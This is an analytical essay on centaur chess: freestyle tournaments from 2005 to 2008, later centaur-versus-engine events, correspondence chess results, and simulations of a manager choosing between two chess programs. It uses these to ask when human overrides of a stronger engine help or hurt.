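Eight larger tournaments followed on the same server between 2005 and 2008. Players call them the PAL/CSS events, after the sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, and the magazine *Computerschach & Spiele*. PAL was also developing Hydra, a chess machine with special-purpose hardware, and wanted strong opposition for it. Each player usually had about an hour per game, plus some seconds for each move. Grandmasters, amateurs and teams could all enter, and the first six events also allowed engines to play without a human. The tournaments therefore had an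 approximate AI-alone baseline, although these engines did not run on the same hardware as the centaurs.

### Two amateurs beat the grandmasters

Two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, were the favourites for the first event in 2005, but neither reached the quarter-finals. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, and concluded that this combination was much stronger than superior hardware alone.

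The winner was an anonymous team called ZackS. Some spectators thought Kasparov was behind it. The players turned out to be Zackary Stephen and Steven Cramton, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers and ratings below 1,700. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own, by 2.5 to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) put the gap between the amateurs and some of their opponents at 1,000 rating points. The standard formula for a player's expected score per game is

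1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's lead in rating points. A lead of 1,000 gives 0.997, so without computers the amateurs could have expected about one draw in 160 games.

In his essay, Kasparov concluded from this that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

The first half of the conclusion fits the results. ZackS scored 6.5 out of 8 in the main tournament, and the 16-processor Hydra, which had no human help, scored 3.5. The second half depends heavily on one team, ZackS. The other three semi-finalists were grandmasters with engines. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who played in the events and reported on them, thought grandmasters with engines were generally stronger than weaker centaur teams. According to Nickel's *Freestyle* (2008), Kasparov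 at first considered ZackS an exception, as most freestyle players did.

Luck does not explain ZackS's win very well either, because the team finished a full point clear in both the qualifier and the main tournament, and then won three knockout matches. But the amateurs did not repeat the win. Stephen missed the final of the second event, and in the fourth, Elissa, a team that included at least one of the two, shared third place.

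"Weak human" is also slightly misleading. Stephen, a statistician, told ChessBase during the tournament that the team's main qualification was having played more than 10,000 engine games on the server (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). Few grandmasters had that sort of practice. The amateurs could not have checked an engine's calculations in their heads, but they could play a line forward to see whether the evaluation held up, or put the same position to another engine. They had also seen thousands of games through to a result, whereas someone taking AI advice on a ten-year plan has no comparable experience.

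### What the people did

Teams prepared their openings well before the game. In *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen and Cramton (2005) explain how they prepared for the third game of the final. Dobrov had neutralised their usual line against the Sicilian Defence in game one, so they switched to one Stephen had tried in hundreds of games on the server. On move seven they chose the move order they thought most likely to lead Dobrov into positions they had studied. It worked, and their preparation lasted 17 moves. By move 16 they had slightly more time than they had started with, because seconds were added for each move, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes. An engine of the time could have played the same moves from a prepared file, but it would not have taken into account what Dobrov was expecting.

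During the game, people had to decide which engine to trust in which kind of position. In a guide for newcomers, *Freestyle tournament*, Nickel (2006) warned that Rybka, a promising new engine that year, lacked knowledge of some endgames and was weak in positions with an attack on the king's side of the board, where he preferred Fritz 9. Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician who won the fifth event on his own in 2007, used this sort of knowledge to win a qualifying game that had looked like a draw. He knew that Rybka misjudged endings with only kings and pawns when they were still some way off, so he searched for one himself and found a winning rook check. The engines he tried afterwards did not rate the move highly in any reasonable time.

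People also directed the search. Engines looked only a limited number of moves ahead, so they missed anything decisive beyond that point, a problem players call the horizon effect. A person could get around it by playing down a promising line to the critical position and restarting the engine from there. ZackS usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Stephen and Cramton then each investigated different lines. For the 2006 final, Nielsen ran one copy of Rybka on a fast borrowed machine to examine the best move deeply. He ran a second copy on his own computer to list two to four alternatives, so he could see whether there was a real choice to make.

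The human players had to choose a move when the engines disagreed with each other or when the team disagreed with all of them. ZackS compared lines mainly between Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. On move 23 of the same game against Dobrov, nearly every engine recommended advancing a pawn on the edge of the board. Stephen and Cramton moved the queen instead, because they thought it would force Dobrov's queen to a worse square before he could push his central pawns. They played the pawn move one turn later. Four moves after the queen move, Fritz still rated Dobrov's position slightly better, but by move 34 almost any engine showed ZackS winning. This doesn't prove that the queen move was better, since the engines' choice might have won too.

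Engines often rated two moves as practically equal, and a person could then choose between them on other grounds. Nickel advised playing the less obvious move, because the opponent's engine would have been working on the expected one and would have to start again. Xakru, a two-person Czech team, won the fourth event. The team explained in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* (Nickel, 2006) that one member, Roman Chytilek, tried to keep as much "fog" and confusion on the board as possible. An engine that assumes perfect replies does not favor a confusing position over a clear one with the same score.

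Some human contributions were harmful. In the third final, a strong Dutch correspondence player competing as Campolungo let the mouse slip on move 17 and turned an equal position into a lost one, then did it again three rounds later. Jörg Blauert, who Nickel thought had perhaps the most human input of any finalist in the fourth event, kept running short of time. Stephen and Cramton admit that they once had Blauert in trouble, argued about what to do and missed the best continuation.

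### Chess judgment and skill with engines

Dividing up the search, noticing that an engine is wasting time and knowing its weaknesses all take skill in running engines, while judging that a position will be bad in thirty moves takes a strategic understanding of chess.

The best example of the latter comes from the first event, where the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, with a computer, beat a more powerful machine playing alone. On move 17 the machine fixed its central pawns on dark squares, where they blocked its dark-squared bishop. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until that bishop was almost all the machine had left, and won 30 moves later. The commentator, Dieter Steinwender, thought that if Kosyrev had foreseen this ending at move 17, the plan must have come from a person, because engines could not plan that far ahead. But he was guessing, and nobody recorded which moves Kosyrev's computer had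 recommended.

Chess titles were less useful than experience with engines. According to Nickel's 2008 article, the first seven champions all had strong hardware, good files of opening moves and advanced knowledge of engines. Only three of the winning entries included a grandmaster or an International Master (the title below grandmaster), and two of those three were the same team, led by Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich. The article's list covers only winners, so it doesn't show how many losing teams had the same advantages. But Nickel also observed that even players from the world's top 100 could keep up only if they had good equipment and knew how to use it. Nickel (2006) reports in *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion* that Krishnan Sasikiran, a grandmaster rated 2,692, won two games and lost three in the third event.

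Chess knowledge still helped. After the third final, Nickel (2006), in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, credited positional ideas from the human players, especially the winners, whose team included the grandmaster Michal Krasenkow. Nielsen, an above-average club player, thought a team needed to avoid any weaknesses in hardware, openings, practice with engines or understanding of chess. He added that a weak player could do well by staying out of the types of position that would expose the weakness. Choosing which problems to face is a little like framing in strategic advice, but much narrower, because the rules of chess already define winning.

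### How engines did on their own

Most freestyle chess events had a main tournament, open to a large field, and then a final for the best eight or ten entries. Centaurs did not always finish first in the main tournaments, contrary to some accounts.

| Event | Winner of the final | Engines playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZackS | One reached the quarter-finals and lost |
| 2 | Zorchamp | One won the main tournament; four reached the final |
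| 3 | Rajlich | About 30 entered; none reached the final |
| 4 | Xakru | One won the main tournament; two reached the final and shared third place with two other entries |
| 5 | Flying Saucers (Nielsen) | At least one qualified, then added people for the final |
| 6 | Rajlich | One won the main tournament but came sixth in the final |
| 7 | Ibermax | No automatic play: people had to enter every move |
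| 8 | Ultima | The same rule |

ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that an engine running on 32 processors finished first in a field of 112 in the sixth main tournament. Engines may have done worse in finals because finalists knew their opponents in advance, so a person could prepare an opening against a predictable program. Luck probably contributed too, since whoever comes first in a large field over eight or nine rounds has usually had some.

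More thinking time seems to have helped the human players. At the second event, with 45 minutes each and five seconds added per move, four engines playing alone reached the final. The organisers then raised this to 60 minutes and 15 seconds to give people more time to analyse, and at the third event no engine playing alone reached the final. That is only two tournaments, and Nickel thought the third could easily have turned out differently. At the fourth, Nielsen estimated, engines playing alone made up 30 to 50 per cent of the preliminary field but only two of the ten finalists. The final was still close, because one of those two, Nebula, would have drawn level on points with Xakru if it had won its last game instead of losing it to Nielsen.

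Whether centaurs won every final depends on whether Zorchamp, the entry from Hydra's sponsors, had human help when it won the second event in April 2006. The name has caused some of the confusion, because in 2005 the Hydra team used it for the machine that played with no human involvement and entered the larger machine, with some human intervention, as Ares01. Readers could naturally assume that Zorchamp was still a pure engine in 2006, now running on all 64 of Hydra's processors.

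Nickel's reports suggest otherwise. In *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, he repeated widespread rumours that the person behind Zorchamp used Hydra alongside other engines, as a centaur would. He was sure only that this person played their own favourite openings instead of the ones a grandmaster had prepared for Hydra. His 2008 list also credits Zorchamp with experience of correspondence chess, which describes a person, not a machine. But in one game that autumn, Zorchamp shuffled its pieces in a won ending until move 100, missing a breakthrough that spectators could find but the engines could not. It was short of time, so a person may have been there but too rushed to help.

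Zorchamp was most likely a centaur in which the machine chose most of the moves. Somebody chose the openings, but nobody outside the team knows how many later moves that person changed. So no entry known to be a pure engine won a final, but the second event is poor evidence for the value of human judgment, because its winner also had far more computing power than almost anyone else.

### What a later engine made of the moves

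Tournament results are a crude measure of who played better, particularly when many games are drawn, as three in four were in the third final. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) examines the moves themselves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, to analyse games from freestyle, computer and correspondence chess. Each of his 4,374 data points is one entrant's performance over at least 100 moves, and 850 of them came from the PAL/CSS events.

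Regan had used Rybka 3 for an earlier version. That might have favoured the many freestyle teams that had consulted earlier Rybkas, whereas only an ancestor of Stockfish, under a different name, existed in those years.

Regan used three measures. Move-matching is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice. Raw average error is how much worse the chosen moves are than Stockfish's choice on average, in units of roughly a pawn. Scaled error adjusts this for the state of the game, because players make larger errors when one side is already ahead. Regan left out positions in which either side led by more than three pawns.

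His main comparison was between the 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers from 2005 to 2008. If the groups had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top places. Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places on move-matching, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both error measures, they took slightly less than half of the top places.

Match rate and average error can rank players differently because match rate doesn't reflect the size of a mistake. Suppose one player matches Stockfish's top move on 70 moves out of 100 and loses 0.10 of a pawn on each of the other 30. The average error is 30 × 0.10 ÷ 100 = 0.03 of a pawn per move. A second player matches only 60 but loses 0.05 on each of the other 40, for an average of 40 × 0.05 ÷ 100 = 0.02. The first player finds the top move more often, but the second has a lower average error because their mistakes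 are smaller.

Regan traces the centaurs' shortfall on error to one group of computer games. About half of the computer performances came from CEGT, which tests engines in long matches, and these dominated the error rankings, ahead of all the other computer events. CEGT's engines had two hours for the first 40 moves, another hour for the next 20 and half an hour for the rest, while most freestyle teams had little more than an hour for a whole game. The error comparison therefore partly reflects thinking time and is somewhat unfair to the centaurs.

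The move-matching result has a different weakness. A team that played whatever three engines agreed on might match a fourth engine more often than any one of the three would, even if no person contributed an idea about chess. Regan also included all the entrants in every PAL/CSS tournament, so his freestyle group contains engines that played alone, and he does not say in his summary how many of the top places they took. Analyzing those engines separately would give a better estimate of what the people added.

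When Regan included engines from the five years after the last PAL/CSS event, freestyle entrants still dominated move-matching and came closer to parity on error. But strong players were already finding less to improve in the engines' moves. In November 2007 Viswanathan Anand, by then world champion, played two computer-assisted games against Vladimir Kramnik and drew both. According to Nickel's report the following spring, Anand said afterwards that in rapid chess it was quite difficult to find a better move than the computer's.

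## Chess after 2008: how the human contribution shrank

By 2013 some freestyle players suspected that they no longer helped their engines, at least in faster games. The economist Tyler Cowen reported this in *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. His book *Average is Over*, published that year, had used freestyle chess as a model for working with intelligent machines. Some people on a forum for users of the engine Rybka thought that a person added nothing at 90 minutes a game but still helped at a day per move. Cowen added that people had been no help for some time at 30 or 60 seconds a game.

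These were opinions rather than results, but Cowen had reasons to expect such a change. Better engines made it harder for people to help in the ways freestyle players had, such as directing the search, managing the clock and preparing opening traps. Disagreements between engines stayed useful for longer, but people had to look deeper to find serious ones, and it became harder to tell which engine was right. Knowing the engines' faults helped less once the best engines had none as obvious as those Nickel listed in 2006.

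### Centaurs against engines, 2014 and 2017

A tournament that began three months after Cowen's post tested the claim at almost the speed he mentioned. Thirty invited players each had 90 minutes per game, plus 15 seconds per move, and could choose before every round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports the score after 18 of the 29 rounds. In 96 games against engines, centaurs had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59, for 53.5 points to 42.5.

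Part of that lead came from moving first more often. The centaurs had White in 54 of the 96 games and scored about 65 per cent with it, against 44 per cent with Black. An equal share of each colour would have given them about 54 per cent, a lead of some 30 rating points. With only 37 decisive games, luck could explain a lead of that size. The centaurs also gained their whole lead against publicly available engines. They scored evenly against a private engine from Abu Dhabi running on very powerful machines, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

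Engines still missed things in 2014, but a human partner did not always help. In one game between two centaurs, Erdogan Günes could have won with a queen check that several engines rated as no better than a draw. He trusted them and exchanged into an equal endgame. His opponent, who was running Komodo while he waited, had noticed within three and a half minutes how strong the check was. When Nickel tested the position later, Stockfish took three minutes to find the win, and Houdini took 80 minutes to show even a slight advantage.

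The balance was closer still at a 2017 event on the same server, Infinity Chess, with $20,000 in prizes. Ozymandias, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum thread, recalculated the standings after about 20 rounds. An engine called Zor was in the lead, another engine was second, and the first centaur was third, half a point behind them. (This leaves out entries that had played only one game.)

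Half a point is too small a margin to show that engines had overtaken centaurs. If 85 per cent of games are draws, luck alone typically moves a player's total over 20 games by about 0.9 of a point. If centaurs and engines really differed in strength by 10 rating points, it would take roughly 700 games between them to show it with reasonable confidence. Centaurs also finished third to sixth, although an announcement before the start had put them at only about a third of the field. Several other centaurs finished near the bottom.

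The standings are rather rough. Ozymandias, one of the players, changed some results that had come from mouse slips or lost connections, and found eight cases in which the server had mislabelled a centaur as an engine or an engine as a centaur. He also thought Zor had been lucky in its opponents, one of whom repeated a losing line that another player had tried four rounds earlier.

That spring, Kasparov still thought that a person with several programs was better than the strongest program alone. When Cowen asked him about this in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017), he said there was "no doubt about it", although it depended on the operator. He would probably have bet on such a team against a cluster of computers running Rybka. His confidence is weak evidence about the engines of 2017, because he gave no recent results and Rybka was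 by then an old engine, which Nickel had described as out of fashion in 2014.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess has tested human–computer teams for longer than any freestyle event. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) gives players 50 days for every ten moves and lets them use engines and databases. In 2013, Regan noted in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* that even finalists saw using engines as a grey area. Ten years later, the reigning world champion called using them necessary.

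A world championship final normally has 17 players, who play each other once, for a total of 136 games. ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* gives the results of the 29th, which ended in 2018. *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), a magazine article by the winner, gives the full results of the 32nd. The federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) covers the 33rd.

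| Final | Years | Draws | Wins | Where the wins came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 123 | 13 | Eight players won at least one game |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 | 17 | Thirteen against one player; one from a clerical error; three others |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 | 10 | All from the death of one player during the event |

The player who lost 13 games in the 32nd final seems to have forfeited most of them, since the games stopped suddenly when his positions were satisfactory. Excluding his games, that final had four wins in 120 games. The 33rd final had no wins in the 120 games that didn't involve Aleksandr Dronov, the former champion who died, and ten players now share the title. Only 15 people started the 34th final, because the organisers could not find 17 qualified players who wanted to take part.

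Edwards won the 32nd title on a tiebreak, with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), he won one game because his opponent apparently made a clerical error when entering a move, and the other against the player who forfeited. The article counted only one ordinary win among the other 120 games, but the results table shows three, not including the clerical error.

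Edwards says his contribution was to combine human reasoning well with computing power. His best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 Edwards played a bishop move that engines had rejected because it let Black trap a knight. He saw that if Black trapped the knight, a bishop sacrifice four moves later would win for White. The engines showed the win only after he had entered the moves and restarted their analysis from the sacrifice. Edwards had written a book about that kind of sacrifice and knew the pattern well.

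In the final, Edwards tried a different plan against Sergey Osipov. He chose an opening with a fixed pawn structure that let him manoeuvre for a long time, and tried to provoke Osipov into pushing a pawn too far. Osipov pushed it part of the way, but Edwards calculated that the next step would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would allow Osipov to claim a draw. So he tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves. When Edwards played Black, he was happy to let the computer find a draw whenever his opponent chose a forcing line.

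He still holds that computers are "nowhere near powerful enough to make the moves" by themselves. But the wins he credits to human ideas date from 2014 to 2017, before neural networks made engines much stronger, and the long plan in the final did not win. He is gloomier in a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), where he writes that such manoeuvring may now be human players' main remaining hope and expects other professions to come under similar strain within a decade.

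### What the draws can hide

The 120 draws in 120 games don't show whether the players still contribute anything. Every game would have been drawn if each engine had made one losing mistake per game and the player had caught it. Every game would also have been drawn if the engines had made no losing mistakes and the players had merely copied out their moves.

A slightly better move often doesn't change the result either, because a player can have a slightly worse position for a whole game and still draw. In another forum thread, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023), a commenter called Uri Blass guessed that all the finalists checked their moves with Stockfish. He also expected that some of them had drawn with moves that Stockfish did not suggest but did not count as mistakes. Such moves may reflect real understanding, but they earn no extra points.

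In the 32nd final, a player rated 2,416 scored as many points as one rated 2,574, so the skill these ratings measure no longer separated the two. Edwards thinks hardware still separates players, and he blames sanctions on computer equipment for a poor Russian result in a team event. But three of the ten players who share the 33rd title are Russian.

Correspondence finals cannot measure synergy either, because every entrant is a person who may use an engine, so there is no AI-alone baseline. Edwards dismisses people who say they could draw with players like him by running Stockfish on a laptop, saying "let them prove it". His challenge is fair and would make a good experiment. If an unattended laptop drew all 16 games in a final, that would at least show that a person wasn't needed to get those draws.

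The federation has instead tried to get more decisive games. *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration* (Bokar, 2025) reports that Gareth Yeo and Tansel Turgut, one of the ten champions, proposed starting from unbalanced positions. The Top Chess Engine Championship, a competition for engines, already does this to avoid endless draws. The trial began in September 2025 with two unrated sections of seven strong players each, in which every pair plays two games (ICCF, *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B*, 2025). One participant, Harvey Williamson, wrote in *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) that he expected 99 per cent of the games to be decisive.

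If Williamson is right, the new format could hide just as much as the old one. If two players take turns with the better side of the same opening and each wins with it, they finish level at 1–1, as they would after two draws. The format separates players only when the starting position is so finely balanced that one of them can win with the better side and draw with the worse, and even then it only compares one centaur with another.

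A second experiment keeps the normal starting position but scores draws differently. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) estimates that around 98 per cent of games in many tournaments are drawn. He organised a test of a scoring system by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar, with 78 games that started in November 2025. A win counts 5–0 and a draw with equal material 2–2, but a player with more material at the end of a drawn game gets 3–1. This might reveal small advantages that ordinary scoring ignores. It also changes the game, because a player who gives up a pawn for a strong attack now scores less than the opponent if the game is drawn with the pawn still missing.

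### When overriding the engine pays

Whether a centaur is at least as good as its engine needs testing, even though the person can always accept the engine's move. A person who always accepts will almost never do worse than the engine, but adds nothing. People who want to add something have to override the engine sometimes, and they will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose a right override gains g points on average and a wrong one costs c. If the chance of being right is p, the expected gain from an override is

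p × g − (1 − p) × c

This is positive only when

p > c ÷ (g + c)

If g and c are equal, the player has to be right more than half the time. A stronger engine raises this threshold because its mistakes tend to be small, so correcting them gains little, while the player's own mistakes do as much harm as ever. It also makes fewer mistakes, which lowers p.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a player works with a weak engine and then with a strong one. Each time, the player corrects half the engine's mistakes but replaces 5 per cent of its good moves with worse ones. A win counts as one point and a draw as half.

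| Per 1,000 moves | Weak engine | Strong engine |
|---|---|---|
| Engine's mistakes | 100 | 20 |
| Mistakes the player corrects | 50 | 10 |
| Good moves the player spoils | 45 | 49 |
| Chance that an override is right (p) | 53% | 17% |
| Gain from a right override (g) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Cost of a wrong override (c) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance needed to break even | 40% | 80% |
| Total effect of the overrides | +6.0 points | −9.3 points |

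With the weak engine, the player's overrides add 50 × 0.30 − 45 × 0.20 = 6 points. With the strong engine, they add 10 × 0.05 − 49 × 0.20 = −9.3 points, so the player makes the team worse despite being just as skilled as before. To break even, the player can spoil no more than one good move in 12 with the weak engine and about one in 400 with the strong one.

A player who knew p for each decision, and overrode the engine only when p was high enough, would never lower the team's expected score. With a strong engine, this player would hardly ever intervene. But players will struggle to learn when to trust themselves if almost every game is a draw whatever they do. Many wrong overrides in correspondence chess probably don't change the result, because several moves hold the draw, so players could keep making them for years without noticing.

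Even a person who accepts every engine move can make the result worse. In timed games, entering moves by hand uses up time, and Nickel points out that an engine playing alone loses none. People also make entry mistakes, such as a mouse slip or, in correspondence chess, the clerical error in the 32nd final. But having more time helps the human. A player with a day per move can follow a suspicious line to its end before deciding, as Edwards did with his bishop sacrifice, and this raises p. That may be why the forum members Cowen cited thought that people still helped at that speed.

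### Which human skills still mattered

Skill at ordinary chess did little to help people play well with an engine. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared 112 players' results in centaur or engine tournaments with their results in ordinary chess between 2000 and 2017. In the engine tournaments, the programs chose the moves, but people still selected the programs, adjusted their settings and prepared their openings.

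In ordinary games, a rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur games, the player's rating had no detectable effect on wins and only a very small one on losses. In engine games, it had no detectable effect on either. The engine's rating did not predict results either. Krakowski and colleagues explain that strong engines were free or cheap, so having one gave nobody a lasting advantage. Critics of AI strategy tools expect the same when every firm can buy the same software.

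A player's record of working with engines did predict results. An improvement of one standard deviation in that record raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing an engine game by 8.4 points. Krakowski and colleagues also found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1,994, below expert level.

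Using past results to predict later ones is slightly circular, so Krakowski and colleagues also tested the number of different engines a player had used as a predictor. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. The evidence on engine tournaments is much more limited. It comes from 122 games, and the effect of human skill was no longer statistically clear in the 74 games with an available engine rating.

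The study compares centaurs only with other centaurs, so it cannot show whether they played better than their engines alone. A good record could mean that a player improved on the engine's moves, or that the player spoiled fewer of them than other players did. Both are skills, but an organisation could avoid spoiling the engine's moves more easily by using them unchanged.

The human contribution seems to have moved as well as shrunk. The changes in chess can be pictured as a shift in where people and engines are complementary, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. People stopped being useful first in very fast games, then perhaps in games of an hour or two, and whether they still help in games with days per move is disputed. The useful tasks also changed, from finding moves towards directing the search, preparing openings and setting up the engines. Cowen expected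 something similar in other jobs. He imagined someone who helps a program read medical scans and adds real value for 13 years, though doing so gets a little harder each year, until they add none.

Even choosing between engines, the human task Cowen expected to last longest, is now partly automatic. The developer of Shredder offered a mode called Triple Brain, which ran two engines and chose between their moves. More recent engines combine different kinds of evaluation in one program. Krakowski and colleagues note that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, won the engine championship in 2019, and that Stockfish regained the title in 2020 after adding a network of its own. That version of Stockfish used the network in most positions and an older, hand-written evaluation when one side was far ahead in material. Freestyle players once had to make such choices themselves. A good player might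 weigh up a difficult disagreement in a way that a fixed rule can't, but the program can apply the rule without taking time to deliberate.

### Are chess centaurs obsolete?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade before the human became a net liability, in a comment reposted on the discussion site LessWrong as *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018). He thought it would have been shorter if researchers had kept working seriously on computer chess after Deep Blue, and in Go he gave it a year at best. He also accused people such as Cowen of encouraging complacency about jobs, arguing that it should have been obvious that engines would keep improving. The title of the repost makes a stronger claim than the comment, that there is "no chance" of any useful combination of human and machine lasting more than ten years.

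Gwern is very probably right that the human is a net liability in fast games. The override calculation supports this, and a person with seconds to decide can hardly check a modern engine. For slower games, the evidence is weaker than his confidence suggests. A net liability means negative synergy, which the 2014 and 2017 tournaments do not establish, because the centaurs were slightly ahead in the first and roughly level in the second. Engines have improved enormously since then, which makes his verdict more likely. But people have the best chance of helping in correspondence chess, and no engine plays alone in the finals there, so those results cannot test his claim.

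The charge of complacency is unfair to Cowen. In a 2013 post, he warned that people might soon add nothing, or less than nothing, and said this had implications for ordinary jobs. The Daily Beast's *Welcome to Tyler Cowen's Future of Genius Machines*, an article about his book, also called it "all but inevitable" that programs would outgrow every freestyle team. The charge fits Kasparov better, since he still had no doubts in 2017.

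A LessWrong reader called norswap objected that nobody can generalise so easily from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess when they liked the lesson. In *A New Useless Class?*, the economist Jason Collins likewise calls extrapolating from freestyle chess "overly simplistic". The same caution applies to Gwern's figure of ten years. Chess engines improved quickly partly because every game gave a clear result. Strategic decisions rarely give one, so people may keep their place in strategic advice for longer, whether or not they are improving it.

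## Simulated chess teams: what it takes to choose between two advisers

A simulation can show what a chess team loses by choosing badly between two advisers, which centaur tournaments cannot do because nobody replayed the games with the move the team rejected. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, built teams from two chess programs and had a third choose whenever the two disagreed. They took the idea from freestyle tournaments, whose players had said it mattered to know when to trust the engine.

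Maia, the stand-in for the human, is a neural network trained on human games to predict what a person would play, including mistakes. Shoresh and Loewenstein chose the version that plays at a rating of 1,900, the level of a strong club player. Its partner, Leela, learned only by playing against itself and often makes moves that people find alien. In this experiment, neither program calculated ahead, and each played the move its network rated highest.

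### Two recommendations and a manager

In every position, Maia and Leela each recommend a move. If they agree, the team plays that move. If they differ, a "manager" picks one of the two and cannot play anything else. Each team played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish, taking both colours from 500 opening positions. Its score is

(wins + ½ × draws) ÷ games

so a team that won 300 games, drew 200 and lost 500 would score 0.4.

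Shoresh and Loewenstein compared three kinds of manager. The expert was a strong version of Stockfish, which evaluated the moves proposed by Maia and Leela and chose the one it rated higher. The trained manager was a network with no prior chess training, which received the position as input but not the two moves. Its training games started from more than 28,000 openings. Each time Maia and Leela disagreed, the team played the game to the end twice, once from each move. The network learned from the results which partner to prefer in a given position.

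The near-ideal manager had access to the programs of both partners and the opponent, so it could play out each partner's recommended move to the end of the game and choose the one with the better result. This would be cheating in a real game, but it gives an idea of how much a team could gain by choosing well between the two partners' recommendations.

In the first experiment the partners were about equally strong, and the opponent was an older Stockfish with the shallowest possible search.

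| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 |
| Expert manager, best result with deeper search | 0.501 |
| Trained manager | 0.5435 |
| Near-ideal manager | 0.799 |

All three kinds of manager achieved synergy, since their teams beat Maia's score of 0.3995. A manager that tossed a coin scored between Maia and Leela, so mixing two styles did not help by itself. With 1,000 games, each score has a standard error of up to 0.016, so the expert's small improvement with deeper search could be luck. The trained manager's lead over the expert is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

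### Knowing chess and knowing the players

Playing its own moves at its deepest search, the expert would have scored 0.942 against this opponent, but as a manager it got the team to about 0.50. The restriction to two moves cannot fully explain this gap, because the near-ideal manager had the same restriction and scored 0.799.

Shoresh and Loewenstein blame the way the expert evaluates a move. It estimates how the game will go if a player as good as itself takes over from there, but Maia and Leela have to play on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maia recommends a sharp attack and Leela a quiet exchange. If the expert played on, it would score 0.9 after the attack and 0.8 after the exchange, so it picks the attack. The team will probably miss the difficult follow-up, and would score 0.4 after the attack and 0.55 after the exchange. A deeper search makes the expert's estimates of its own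 scores more accurate, but it needs to compare the team's scores.

Economists call this difficulty in allowing for what others don't know the curse of knowledge. It does no harm when there is only one decision to make, where the best judge of the moves is also the best manager. Strategy rarely involves just one decision. A consultant who knows an industry thoroughly may recommend the plan that would work best if the client's company were better run.

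The trained manager avoided the problem because it learned from games that the team itself had finished. Shoresh and Loewenstein examined the network to see whether it had become a chess expert. It had learned some chess, since it gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares and more to pieces under attack than to safe ones. But it gave no special weight to the moves that Maia or Leela would recommend, so it was apparently evaluating the players rather than the moves.

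It is hard to describe what the network had learned about the players. It had a weak tendency to choose Maia later in the game and when the opponent had fewer moves available. A second network that was given only 15 familiar features of the position, such as material and the freedom of the king, still scored 0.47 as manager. A simple weighted sum of the same features chose the same partner every time. In an experiment published in 1982, Kopec and Bratko had found that machines were better at tactics and people at positional play, especially with pawn structures, but nobody could have managed this team with a rule of that sort.

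The comparison between the two managers is imperfect. The trained manager had practised against the same opponent it met in the test, so it may have learned that opponent's weaknesses as well as its partners' strengths. Also, only the expert saw the recommended moves. A manager that saw the moves and learned from the team's results might have beaten both, but Shoresh and Loewenstein did not test one.

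### When one partner is much stronger

The second experiment matters more for strategic advice, because the partners are not equals in most current uses of AI for checkable work. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia unchanged and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela. They strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5 against it.

At the smallest of the three gaps, both realistic managers still improved on Leela alone. This time the expert gained more than the trained manager, so knowledge of the players is not always more useful than knowledge of chess. At the two larger gaps, neither realistic manager gained anything. The near-ideal manager still improved considerably at every gap.

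The successful manager rarely chose Maia. Maia's useful moves were few, but some of them decided games. They are hard to learn because a manager that always chooses Leela is right nearly every time and gets little practice at spotting the exceptions. Choosing Maia at the wrong moment is also very damaging, as it is when a centaur wrongly overrides a strong engine. A weaker adviser may therefore give valuable advice that the person in charge can't distinguish from the rest. That person would do better to always follow the stronger adviser, even though this means missing the weaker one's good advice.

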